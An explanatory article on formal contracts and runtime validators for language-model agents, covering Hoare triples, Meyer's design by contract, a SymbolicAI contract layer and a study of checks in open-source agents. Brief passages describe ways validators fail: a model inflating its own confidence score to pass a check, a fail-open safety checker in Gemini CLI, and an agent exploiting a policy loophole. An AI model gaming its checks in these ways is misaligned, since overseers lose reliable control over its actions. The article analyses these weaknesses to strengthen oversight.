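# Formal contracts and runtime validators for language-model agents

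## Contracts, checks and language-model agents: the basic ideas

In software engineering, a contract is an explicit statement of what must hold before, during and after a piece of work, written so that a program or a person can check it. Computer scientists developed the idea from the late 1960s onwards to reason about ordinary programs. Much of the work applying it to agents built on large language models dates from 2025 and 2026. These agents edit databases, send messages and spend money, and nobody can prove in advance that they will do so correctly. Their contracts therefore rely on runtime validators, which are procedures outside the agent that check an input, action or result against a stated condition while the agent is working, then accept or reject it.

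### Models, harnesses and traces

A large language model takes in text and returns text. On its own it cannot look up an order or move money. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use the word harness for the software layer between the model and its environment. The harness runs in a loop. It sends the model a prompt, carries out any action the model's output asks for, and adds the result to the next prompt. The model and harness together make an agent. An output that asks for an action is a tool call, usually the name of a function with its arguments. A tool call has no effect until the harness executes it, so the harness can inspect a proposed payment before any money moves. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists such inspection among the harness's duties, along with deciding when the agent must stop and controlling its budget,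 which limits the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), calls, time or money it may use.

An agent's performance depends on both its model and its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. A model's test results in one harness are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

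A session is an agent's work from the opening request until the harness stops. Its trace is the recorded sequence of states, actions and results. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of this kind, which the harness can only add to and which a developer can use to reconstruct the whole run. A validator can still be misled if it reads the wrong part of the trace. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a travel agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using ordinary code to compare the agent's report with the real state.

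### The Hoare triple

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for the link between a program and the conditions around it, building on earlier work by Robert Floyd. Its modern form is

{P} C {Q}

and it means: if P holds before the program C runs, and C terminates, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, give a one-line example, {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}. Any x above zero gives an x + 1 above one, so the triple is valid. Nothing follows from it about a run that starts with x = −3.

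Hoare's example divides one whole number x by another, y, through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For x = 17 and y = 5, the loop runs three times and ends with r = 2 and q = 3. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. The proof uses the equation x = r + y × q, which holds before the loop starts and after every pass, because subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q leaves the sum unchanged. A condition that must hold at every step like this is called an invariant.

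If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 forever. Hoare's theorem has no precondition that excludes this case, but it is still valid because a triple covers only runs that end, a limit Hoare acknowledged. Proving that a program terminates takes a separate argument. For an agent that loops until the model's output marks the task as finished, there is usually no such argument. The practical substitute is a budget, which guarantees that the session ends, though possibly without a result.

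Triples can also be chained. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} are both valid, then so is {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}, where the semicolon means "and then". From {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1} and {y > 1} z := 2 × y {z > 2} it follows that a positive x leads to a z above 2. Whoever writes the second program needs to know only the shared middle condition R and can ignore how the first one works. Ding and colleagues used this to break up systems of as many as 143,000 lines of code, with a language model writing a contract for each function and then reasoning about the functions one at a time. They found 522 bugs that the developers' own testing had missed. (A language model's reasoning is not a proof, so they also generated test cases to confirm the bugs.)

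### Who owes what to whom

Hoare's triples do not specify who must make P true. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, answered that question by comparing a software contract to one with a Paris courier. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier, as supplier, must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with parcels that are too big, too heavy or unpaid. Each party's obligation benefits the other. In software, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine. The caller must make the precondition true, and the routine must then make the postcondition true.

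Blame follows the same division. A failed precondition is a bug in the caller and frees the routine from its obligations, while a failed postcondition is a bug in the routine. Because each condition is the responsibility of only one party, Meyer argued that a routine should not recheck what its caller has already promised, a conclusion many programmers resisted. Meyer's invariants apply to a whole class of objects. They must hold when an object is created and after every call from outside, although a routine may break them briefly while it runs. A replacement routine may require less than the original or guarantee more, but it may not require more or guarantee less. This rule is a sensible test to apply when a developer swaps one model for another under an unchanged contract.

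Meyer's language, Eiffel, can check these conditions while a program runs, mainly to help with debugging. This assumes that a violation reveals a mistake, which somebody then fixes. Eiffel Software's tutorial states that contracts govern the relationship between two software modules, and that ordinary "if" statements should be used instead to catch problems such as a user's typing errors.

Language models don't fit this picture well. When a model proposes a refund of €90 on an €80 order, there is no faulty line of code to fix, and the same prompt may produce the right figure on the next attempt. In this respect, a model's output is more like user input than the result of a routine. Contracts for agents keep Meyer's form and division of duties, but the checks must keep running in production, and the harness must handle failed postconditions as ordinary events.

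### Proof over all runs, checks on one run

Static verification proves properties of all possible executions of a program, whereas runtime verification checks a single execution (*COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, 2019). In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. They argue for three possible verdicts (true, false and inconclusive) because the monitor has read only the part of the run that has already happened. For example, if the condition is that no refund may precede the identity check, the verdict is inconclusive until one of the two happens. It then becomes permanently false if the refund came first, or permanently true if the identity check did. A condition such as "refunds never exceed the order's value" can become false at any moment, but it cannot become true while the session is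 open, since the next step might still break it.

A verdict about one run is much weaker than a proof because it doesn't guarantee anything about later sessions. Runtime verification, as Leucker and Schallhart define it, only detects violations, so something else, here the harness, has to block the action or end the session. The harness can prevent a payment if the check runs before it, but a check on the finished trace can only report it.

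The weaker method is worth accepting because the stronger one is hard to apply when C is a model call. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) lists the obstacles as the randomness of language models, their makers' continual updates, and the opacity of their internal reasoning. Because models are random, one good run is poor evidence that the next will be good. Anthropic calculates that an agent which succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Opacity rules out Hoare's method more directly, because the rules of proof work through a program statement by statement. A model has no such statements, only billions of numerical weights, which customers of a commercial provider usually cannot see. Runtime verification needs neither statements nor weights. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) covers black-box systems, for which no reliable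 model exists and which an observer knows only through their executions.

Natural language makes formal contracts for agents hard to write. The input to a model call can be any text, so a precondition cannot easily separate requests the model will handle well from those it will not. The rules the agent should obey also tend to begin as prose, which someone has to translate into formal conditions. If the translation is wrong, a monitor built on it will enforce the wrong rule even when it works as designed. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and called this translation step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from prose into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

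*SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) treats runtime verification as a complement to static proof, and Hoare's chaining rule shows how the two can work together. Let C₁ be a model call that proposes a refund, and C₂ the ordinary code that pays it. Let R be the condition that the refund is no more than what remains of the order's value. Nobody can prove that R always holds after C₁, but a programmer may well be able to prove {R} C₂ {Q}, where Q states that the books balance. If the harness tests R after the model call and runs C₂ only if the test succeeds, then every payment that completes leaves the books balanced, whatever the model proposed. Like Hoare's, this guarantee applies only to runs that complete, so a harness that rejected every refund would also satisfy it.

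### Conditions that code decides and conditions that a model judges

This argument needs a test that is always right about R. For the refund limit, code can do this by comparing two numbers. No program of ordinary rules can reliably decide whether "the tone of the reply is professional", so developers usually ask a second language model to judge it. According to Anthropic, checks in code are fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject good answers that take an unexpected form, while model judges can handle open-ended answers but cost more, vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders.

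A validator can pass something bad (false acceptance) or block something good (false rejection). A check in code tests exactly the condition as written, so it can make either error when that condition is wrong. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, had the model GPT-4o write a postcondition for a programming puzzle that sometimes has no solution. With probability 0.73, it wrote one that tested the "no solution" answer incompletely and so accepted both a correct program and the most common wrong one. Newer models will write better conditions, but the logic still allows conditions that rule out nothing, since {P} C {true} is a valid triple for every program C.

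False rejections appear in Anthropic's account of testing agents. An audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench found that tests could require a script at a file path the task had never mentioned, so an agent could do everything right and still fail. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected answer, but the check marked the run as a failure. Whether this was a false rejection depends on whose contract the check was meant to enforce, since the airline might have wanted the run rejected.

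When a model acts as the judge, the balance between missing bad results and blocking good ones also depends on how rare bad results are. Suppose 20 replies in 1,000 are unprofessional, and a judge catches 18 of them but blocks 5% of the good ones. It then blocks 49 good replies, which is nearly three quarters of all the replies it blocks.

### A refund agent and its contract

Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a customer-service agent handling a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, finish within ten turns and show empathy, which a model judges. A shop could turn much the same conditions into a contract that its harness enforces during the session. For an €80 order, the contract might read as follows.

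| Part of the contract | Condition | When the harness checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The customer has paid for the order and passed the identity check | Before it executes a refund |
| Invariant | All refunds on the order add up to at most €80 | Before and after every tool call |
| Postcondition | The payments database shows the agreed refund, and the customer has a confirmation | Before it closes the session as successful |
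| Budget | At most ten model calls | Before each model call |

Suppose the agent refunds €30 for a damaged item, the customer complains again, and the model proposes refunding another €60. Each amount is below €80, so a limit on single refunds would allow both. The invariant compares the total, €90, with €80, and the harness refuses the call.

The shop will probably also write "never refund more than the order's value" into the model's instructions. This is guidance, which is anything that changes what the model tends to propose, such as instructions, hints or error messages. In validation, a procedure outside the agent accepts or rejects an input, action or result. Gertler and colleagues stress that standing instructions are only text that the model sees, and that a mandatory check must not be left to the model's discretion. The same event can involve both guidance and validation. If the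 harness refuses an action and tells the model that €50 is left, the refusal is validation and the remark about the €50 is guidance.

Code can check all four conditions in the table, but they leave a good deal out. An agent could pay the full €80 to a customer with no valid complaint and still satisfy every row. To prevent that, the shop would need a condition about whether the customer deserves the money. Checking it would probably require a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

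Even the arithmetic can fail if two sessions handle the same order at once. Each finds that the shop has refunded nothing so far, each approves €80, and the shop pays €160. Meyer described the same problem in 1992 with a queue that has one free place. One caller checks that there is room, but another takes the place before the first can use it. The harness has to make the comparison and the payment a single step, for instance by locking the order's record until the money is sent.

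## A contract around a single model call

An agent's smallest unit of work is one model call, and a contract for it needs only a condition on the input and a condition on the output. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that puts such a contract around every call. DbC stands for design by contract, Meyer's term. The layer is part of SymbolicAI, a Python framework from the Austrian company ExtensityAI that combines model calls with ordinary code. Leoveanu-Condrei reports no experiment, so the design can be judged only by its logic and by tests of similar systems.

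### From input to accepted output

Suppose the shop with the refund agent uses one call to turn a customer's email into a refund proposal with an order number, an amount and a reason. The layer works in five phases.

1. **Type check of the input.** The layer checks that the input has the declared fields, with the right kind of value in each. It relies on Pydantic, a Python library for describing and checking data.
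2. **Precondition check.** A method called `pre`, which the programmer writes, either returns "true" or raises an error with a message such as "The order number is missing". If the programmer has switched on input repair, a model then rewrites the input with the help of that message.
3. **Optional intermediate step.** Ordinary code can transform the input or add to it. The shop could use this step to look up that €80 of the order is still refundable.
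4. **Generation.** The model fills in the fields of the output, guided by a fixed description of the task and by the programmer's description of each field.
5. **Postcondition check.** A method called `post` tests the output, for instance that the amount is at most €80 and the reason is not empty. If it raises an error, the model tries again with the error message in its prompt.

The error message thus guides the next attempt. If the model first proposes €90, for example, the message tells it that only €80 remains. If the second attempt has the right amount but no reason, `post` rejects it too. In Leoveanu-Condrei's design, the third prompt contains both messages, which should keep the model from adding a reason but going back to €90. According to the current documentation, ExtensityAI's *Contracts*, this accumulation is off by default, so the third prompt contains only the message about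 the missing reason. The stated concern is that a long list of old and partly contradictory errors may confuse the model. Output repair is on by default, with up to five tries.

### A triple with a probability

A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} covers every run that ends, which is too much to promise of a model call. Leoveanu-Condrei had sketched the contract layer in a blog post a few months earlier, *Taming Uncertainty* (2025), signed futurisold, and wrote the weaker promise as

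{P} C {Q} [p]

where p is the probability that C produces a valid output. The later paper estimates it by counting:

P_succ = (runs in which every check passed) / N

for N independent runs. A running system can keep the same average over its last N calls. Such a sliding window would reveal that a provider's update had lowered the rate, though a short window gives a noisy figure. If 95 of the last 100 calls passed, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 89% and 98%.

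P_succ is a weaker guarantee than the notation suggests, because it is an average over whichever inputs happened to arrive, while Hoare's P covers every input that satisfies it. A rate of 95% may mean 95% on every email, or 100% on short emails and 50% on the one in ten that is long. In the second case, the rate would fall if a shop started to receive more long emails, even if the model and the contract stayed the same.

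To simplify reporting, Leoveanu-Condrei also multiplies the success rates of groups of checks as if the groups were independent, while acknowledging that they may not be. With three groups that each pass 90% of the time, the product is 73%. The true rate at which all three pass is 90% if they fail on the same inputs, and 70% if their failures never coincide. Counting the runs in which every check passed gives this rate without assuming independence.

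Above all, P_succ counts outputs that passed the checks. How many of those are correct depends on the checks.

### Repairing the input

Input repair makes the precondition true, a duty that Meyer gave to the caller. Suppose the precondition asks for an eight-digit order number and the customer has left it out. The repair model has to produce an object that passes, and Leoveanu-Condrei's account of repair allows it to fill a field with a value extracted from the text or with a default. Any eight digits will pass, so the call may return a well-formed proposal about somebody else's order. This doesn't violate the triple, because P was true of the input the model received, even though the caller never sent that input.

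Repair is fairly harmless when it changes only the form of an input, such as the way a date is written. When it can change facts, the postcondition should compare the output with the original input. This is slightly awkward in SymbolicAI because `post` receives only the output, so the programmer has to store the input where `post` can read it. A sample contract in ExtensityAI's documentation tries to do this to limit how many quotations an answer contains, but its code skips the comparison if it finds no stored input. Input repair is off by default, which seems the right choice.

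### The method that always runs

Each contracted class has a main method, `forward`, which holds the program's own logic. The layer calls `forward` in a Python `finally` block, which runs whether or not an error occurred before it, so a failed contract never stops the program. Leoveanu-Condrei describes this as behaviour degrading from verified to best-effort.

The paper presents this fallback as an embodiment of Meyer's invariants, whereas the earlier blog post described it as a replacement for them. The blog post is closer to the usual meaning of "invariant", since a "finally" block ensures only that some code runs, not that any condition holds. Under the default settings, whatever `forward` returns must still have the declared type, even after a contract fails. The optional "graceful" setting removes this guarantee because it suppresses the errors and skips the final type check.

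Best effort is often good enough for summarizing a document, but it can be dangerous for a refund. The earlier argument that the books always balance depended on a harness that runs the payment code only after the check has succeeded. If a programmer puts the payment inside `forward` and forgets to test whether the contract succeeded, the shop also pays on rejected proposals. ExtensityAI tells programmers that they must make this test and shows how to raise the stored error again so that the failure blocks execution, but programmers still have to remember to add that code.

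The layer has two less obvious gaps. First, `forward` may alter an output after `post` has approved it (one of the documentation's examples appends a few words to the text), and the layer then rechecks only the type. Second, a fallback can look like a checked result. After a failure, the sample contract for answering questions returns a request to rephrase the question. This request has the same object type as a real answer, with a coverage score of 0, well below the minimum the contract sets. The receiving program can tell them apart only by checking the score or a separate success flag.

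### Equivalence under a contract

Leoveanu-Condrei postulates that any two agents that satisfy the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. They may still differ in success probability, cost and ability to meet harder conditions. This equivalence would let a developer replace one model with another, or with a rule-based program, without changing the rest of the system.

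Models that satisfy the same contracts are equivalent only "with respect to those contracts". If `post` always returns "true", all models that can fill in the fields are equivalent. According to ExtensityAI's documentation, without explicit checks on content, the layer will return placeholder text as long as it has the right type. Two models that both keep refunds under €80 can differ completely in which customers they refund.

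Some checks are weaker than they look because they test a number that the model itself supplies. In the blog post's example, the model extracts facts from a legal document and assigns each one a confidence score, which must be above a threshold. The documentation's coverage score, the fraction of an answer that the evidence supports, is also the model's own estimate. When such a check fails, the error message includes the score and the threshold, so the easiest repair is to write a higher number. A postcondition that ordinary code can check without the model's estimate, such as whether a quoted sentence occurs in the source document, would not have this weakness.

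### The arithmetic of retries

Validation with retries can raise quality a good deal even when the validator makes mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of a model's outputs are good, the validator passes 10% of the bad ones (false acceptance) and blocks 5% of the good ones (false rejection), and attempts are independent.

A single attempt is good and accepted with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and bad and accepted with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The validator therefore accepts an attempt with probability 0.78, and about 2.6% of accepted attempts (0.02 / 0.78) are bad. It rejects all three attempts with probability 0.22³, or about 1.1%. Overall, 96.4% of calls end with a good output, 2.5% with a bad one and 1.1% with none. Without the validator, 20% would end with a bad one.

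Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, then N attempts end in a correct accepted answer with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first, the share of accepted answers that are correct, does not depend on N, so the product cannot exceed 97.4% here. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances cap the accuracy of resampling, however much computing power it uses.

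The two kinds of error have very different effects on that ceiling. If the validator passed 1% of bad outputs instead of 10%, the bad share of accepted outputs would fall from 2.6% to about 0.3%. Removing all false rejections would lower it only to 2.4%, because the main effect of a false rejection is another attempt. With the same validator but a model that produces good outputs only 40% of the time, nearly 14% of accepted outputs would be bad.

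### Attempts that resemble each other

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. Iyengar cites Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model that solves mathematics problems from one benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct 96% of the time. Using the measured solve rate for each problem lowers that figure to 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

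Something similar can happen to the 80% in the illustration. Suppose the model is always right on 80% of inputs and always wrong on the other 20%, while the validator's errors stay independent across attempts. This changes the probabilities for later attempts but not for the first.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted, independent attempts | Bad share of accepted | Accepted, fixed easy and hard inputs | Bad share of accepted |
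|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 2.6% | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 85.4% | 6.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.6% | 93.0% | 14.0% |

With fixed inputs, nearly all good outputs pass within the first two attempts. After that, retrying mainly gives the validator more chances to make a mistake on hard cases. About 90% of the outputs first accepted on the third attempt are bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematical reasoning, where the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. A harness could use this with little overhead by recording which attempt passed and trusting late acceptances less.

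If the model instead returns the same output each time and the validator gives the same result, three attempts do no better than one. The call succeeds 78% of the time and 2.6% of accepted outputs are bad, however many attempts are allowed.

Adding validators doesn't necessarily help, because their errors can coincide too. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of hard science questions.

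### Tests of comparable loops

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Amit Verma, 2026) studies Pydantic itself and is the closest match to SymbolicAI's loop. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions in three steps, each with its own required format. When an output failed validation, the model got up to three more attempts, with the error message added to the prompt. On the first attempt, 75.7% of outputs were valid, and 948 of 973 runs eventually completed all three steps. If the four attempts had been independent, each with a 75.7% chance of success, about 10 of the 2,896 steps would have been left unfinished. The actual number was 25, of which 24 came from Claude Haiku 4.5.

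Those 24 failures are a clear case of correlated errors. In all 475 of its steps, Haiku 4.5 first wrapped its answer in formatting marks that the parser could not read, but it soon stopped after receiving the error message. Some of the wrapped answers also had a field that was too long, which the parser could not detect until the wrapping was gone. In each of the 24 abandoned steps, the same field exceeded its limit on every attempt, and in 23 of them the model received the length error only once before running out of attempts. Verma suggests removing the wrapping before validation so that the first error message reports the underlying fault, but has not tested this. The study also checked only whether outputs had the required form, and it gives no false acceptance rate, which sets the ceiling.

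*Forethought* has a more ambitious contract layer, which checks outputs and prerequisites and provides recovery paths for failures. *Forethought* (2026) reports average accuracy across airline tasks, retail tasks and a function-calling benchmark. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 77.7% with the layer and 39.1% without it. With Haiku 4.5, it was 82.4% and 66.4%. The GPT-OSS-120B gap probably overstates the layer's benefit. That model scored 59.3% with no Forethought program at all, so removing the layer seems to have left a program that did not work well without it. The figures come from single runs, and the comparison removes checks and recovery together, so their separate effects are unknown.

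Testing whether error messages help beyond giving the model another attempt requires a comparison with blind retries, in which the model gets only the original prompt again. Yuvraj Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared the two on 378 programming tasks with small code models. With up to eight retries, a model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of tasks blind, but only 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output. Without the blind retries for comparison, the feedback would have appeared to add 12.2 percentage points over no retry at all. Feedback probably did worse because the models anchored on their earlier program. When they saw it, they produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, against 2% to 14% when retrying blind. The penalty shrank as models improved and was statistically undetectable at 7 billion parameters, so it may not apply to today's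 leading models.

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) likewise found no reliable difference between feedback and fresh attempts on planning puzzles when both could use the same number of tokens. Feedback cleared the original fault in 175 of 417 first revisions, compared with 70 for fresh attempts, but 132 of those 175 revised plans then failed elsewhere. A validator must therefore rerun every check after a repair, including those the previous attempt passed.

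The content of the validator's error message can matter a great deal. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested different messages on 50 small text-based games in which a model had to submit a plan of commands. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 14 games with the bare error message, 18 when the message identified the faulty command, and 36 when it also listed the commands allowed at that point. Prose worked about as well as a structured record with the same information. Every retry prompt included the rejected plan, so the experiment compared messages with each other but not with a blind retry. Still, a list of valid commands gives the model information about the game that it could not easily work out, whereas a failing test on a clearly specified program often adds no such information. For the refund contract, "at most €80 remains" is a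 more useful message than "amount too high".

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran several code-repair tools with three low-cost models for up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and the benefit was close to zero after five to seven, so SymbolicAI's default of five seems reasonable. They also ran one tool with and without the tests that the program had to pass in the initial prompt. Without the tests, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks almost tenfold on average. With them, it added less than 5%. Much of the apparent success of repair therefore came from giving the model requirements that the initial prompt had left out. Similarly, the one unfinished run in Amit Verma's study that did not come from Haiku 4.5 failed because GPT-4o mini used up its tries on the only condition that the prompt had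 never stated.

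## Which contracts real programs attach to their model calls

SymbolicAI's contract layer is a proposal for guarding model calls. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what programmers do in practice, using 40 popular open-source agents with 13.4 million lines of code in four programming languages. The sample includes the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, the personal assistant OpenClaw, and agents for research, web browsing and finance. In 82% of the places where these programs call a model, code checks something both before and after the call. Only 5.3% of these places meet every condition that Weng and colleagues judged the call to need, and that figure depends on how they decided what a call needs.

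### A program step handed to a model

The unit of analysis is the call site, meaning any point at which a program sends a prompt to a model and then uses what comes back. Weng and colleagues write this step as

C = M(π(x))

where x is the program's current state, π is the template that turns the state into a prompt, and M is the model. For the refund agent, x would include the customer's email and the order record, π would add the instructions, and M(π(x)) would be the proposed refund. C is also the middle term of Hoare's triple {P} C {Q}, and since a model call cannot guarantee Q, the program around it has to check.

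A contract for a model call has three parts. Precondition constraints limit when the program makes the call and with which inputs. Prompt constraints shape the request through instructions, a required output format or fixed settings. Postcondition constraints limit which replies the program accepts. Some call sites do several jobs, such as planning for one part of the program and summarizing for another, and each job needs its own contract. The 496 call sites therefore have 579 contracts.

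Weng and colleagues also traced what happens to the 917 separate outputs in the models' replies. About 48% can determine what the program does next or run as code. About 71% go only to the program or to other models, so no user sees them before they take effect.

STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, has an especially weak postcondition. Its prompt instructs the model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No.", with a reason number after a "No". The code tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic after any other reply, including "no" in lower case or a refusal to answer.

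### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues grade each constraint by how strongly the program makes it hold.

- **Prompt-only:** the program states the constraint to the model and never verifies it. TradingAgents, a finance agent, asks its market analyst for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. A ninth indicator would pass.
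- **Code-checked:** the program tests the constraint and rejects or repairs a value that violates it. UFO, an agent that operates Windows applications, uses Pydantic to validate the model's reply.
- **Capability-bound:** the model cannot violate the constraint because it lacks the means. If the refund agent's summarizing step has no access to the payment tool, a bad summary cannot move money.

Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* documentation describes two levels of restriction on tools. Users can write a rule that denies a tool call only when its arguments match a pattern. The tool then stays visible to the model, and code blocks the matching calls. A rule that denies the tool altogether also hides it from the model.

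Hiding a tool makes a constraint capability-bound only if the harness also refuses calls to that tool, as Gemini CLI's rule does. Models sometimes call tools they were not offered, and Weng and colleagues found that the agent Goose accepted the names of such tools.

The levels are separate from the three parts of the contract. For example, a prompt constraint need not be prompt-only. The research agent DeerFlow uses code to wrap untrusted messages in tags before they enter the prompt, so the wrapping doesn't depend on the model, although the model may still ignore the tags.

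Weng and colleagues found 5,017 constraints in the programs, of which 70.5% were code-checked, 7.6% capability-bound and 21.9% prompt-only. Some prompt-only constraints, such as a request to reason carefully, are hard to check in code. But 268 others concerned only the form of the output, such as the length of a list, which code can always check.

Many of the code checks serve to keep the program running. After a call, the most common mechanisms extract the usable part of a reply (557 constraints) or handle errors and retry (479). Only 114 constraints test whether a value is in an allowed set or range. Programs also don't guard call sites more carefully when the outputs can steer the program or run as code. At those sites, 6.7% of constraints were capability-bound, compared with 9.8% elsewhere.

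### How the researchers decided what a call needs

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues compare the implemented contract with an expected contract, which covers what the call's job requires. They use four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The first reads the code and describes the call's job without mentioning how the program does it. The second derives the expected contract from that description alone, because an analyst who has read the code tends to miss the checks that the code omits. The third sees only the code and extracts the implemented contract, and the fourth compares the two contracts.

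The expected contract includes a constraint only if a concrete failure could occur without it, it rejects no legitimate result, and the other constraints do not already imply it. For a refund proposal, "the amount is at most what remains of the order's value" would qualify, because it would block a €90 refund on an €80 order. "The reason has at least twenty words" would fail the second criterion, because it would reject good short reasons. The agent also sets the level of assurance that each constraint requires.

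Three of the study's authors reviewed the agents' work, some steps in full and others by sample, and made 17,428 judgements. Those who reviewed the expected contracts could not see the code. Two reviewers labelled each item independently, and the third settled disagreements. Agreement between the two was 0.91 to 0.99 on Gwet's AC1, which allows for chance agreement. AC1 stays high when nearly all labels are the same, while Cohen's kappa, the more common measure, can be much lower. When reviewers judged whether a job description was free of implementation details, AC1 was 0.92 and kappa was 0.33.

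If the two reviewers were equally strict, these values imply that they agreed on about 93% of descriptions. But when one objected to a description, the other also objected only a little more than a third of the time. This disagreement probably had little effect on the main result, because excluding the calls with the 48 flagged descriptions changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

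A more serious weakness is that the reviewers judged lists a model had already written. Two people can agree that every item on a list is reasonable even if they would have written different lists. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might include slightly different constraints, but they don't report having another model or the systems' own developers derive the constraints from scratch, which would show how much the lists differ. They also point out that 15% of the expected constraints have no counterpart in the code, which does show that the expected contracts aren't simply copies of it. But an agent that listed too many constraints would also produce some with no counterpart in the code.

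### Checks that cover only part of what is needed

By this standard, programs did not fully enforce 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. For 39% of all expected constraints, the program checked the right property but only for some values, conditions or paths. In SWE-agent, for instance, only one of the parsers enforces the limit of one action per reply. Another 15% of expected constraints were missing entirely. For 5%, the program allowed the behaviour that the constraint forbids, and for 4% it applied the constraint too late or too weakly.

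| Part of the contract | Constraints found in the code | Share enforced by the program | Expected constraints not fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | 1,450 | 99% | 62% |
| Prompt | 1,617 | 33% | 47% |
| Postcondition | 1,950 | at least 97% | 72% |

Postconditions have the most gaps, although they look very well protected if one counts only the checks that exist. Programs often check a reply's form but not its meaning, such as whether the proposed action was among those offered. Constraints that required a capability to be absent were also poorly enforced. Programs left out the capability for only 25% of them, and relied instead on a code check for 40% and a prompt instruction for 8%.

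The 5.3% figure overstates the shortfall, because a call site counts only if it satisfies its whole contract, and the average site has between five and six expected constraints. If programs met each of five constraints with an independent probability of 90%, only 59% of sites would pass. The median site satisfied a third of its contract, which gives a better idea of the shortfall.

Some gaps cause a program to approve a call when the safety check itself fails. Gemini CLI has an optional component, separate from the fixed rules described above, that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if the checker reported an error, but the component has already converted the error into an approval. Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps of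 this "fail-open" kind.

Studies with simpler standards also found widespread weaknesses. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024) reported that 83 of 100 applications did not validate the format of the model's input. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects for nine poor practices, including failing to request output in a fixed structure, and found at least one in 73.5% of projects. Their detector missed about 28% of known instances, and about 91% of those it flagged were correct. Such scans don't require the difficult step of judging what each call needs, but they cannot detect that a refund agent lacks a refund limit.

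Ordinary testing may also miss these gaps. According to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), agent projects still rely mostly on conventional regression tests, and they test much less systematically whether an agent oversteps its boundaries.

All 40 systems in Weng and colleagues' sample had gaps, with rates from 33% to 85%. The study covers one version of each system and excludes frameworks and closed-source agents. Commercial developers may have better checks that outsiders cannot see, but the study gives no evidence either way.

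### From a gap to a failure

A gap can cause harm only if a bad reply gets through it and the program acts on that reply. Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 gaps by hand and found 290 where this could happen. In 114 of these (7% of all gaps), enforcing the missing constraint would break or narrow the path to harm. The 114 gaps belong to 60 distinct faults, 22 of which could occur through a model's own error, without an attacker.

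The other 93% of gaps may still cause harm. The researchers set aside gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a poorer result, and a poorer result can matter a great deal to someone relying on a research agent's report.

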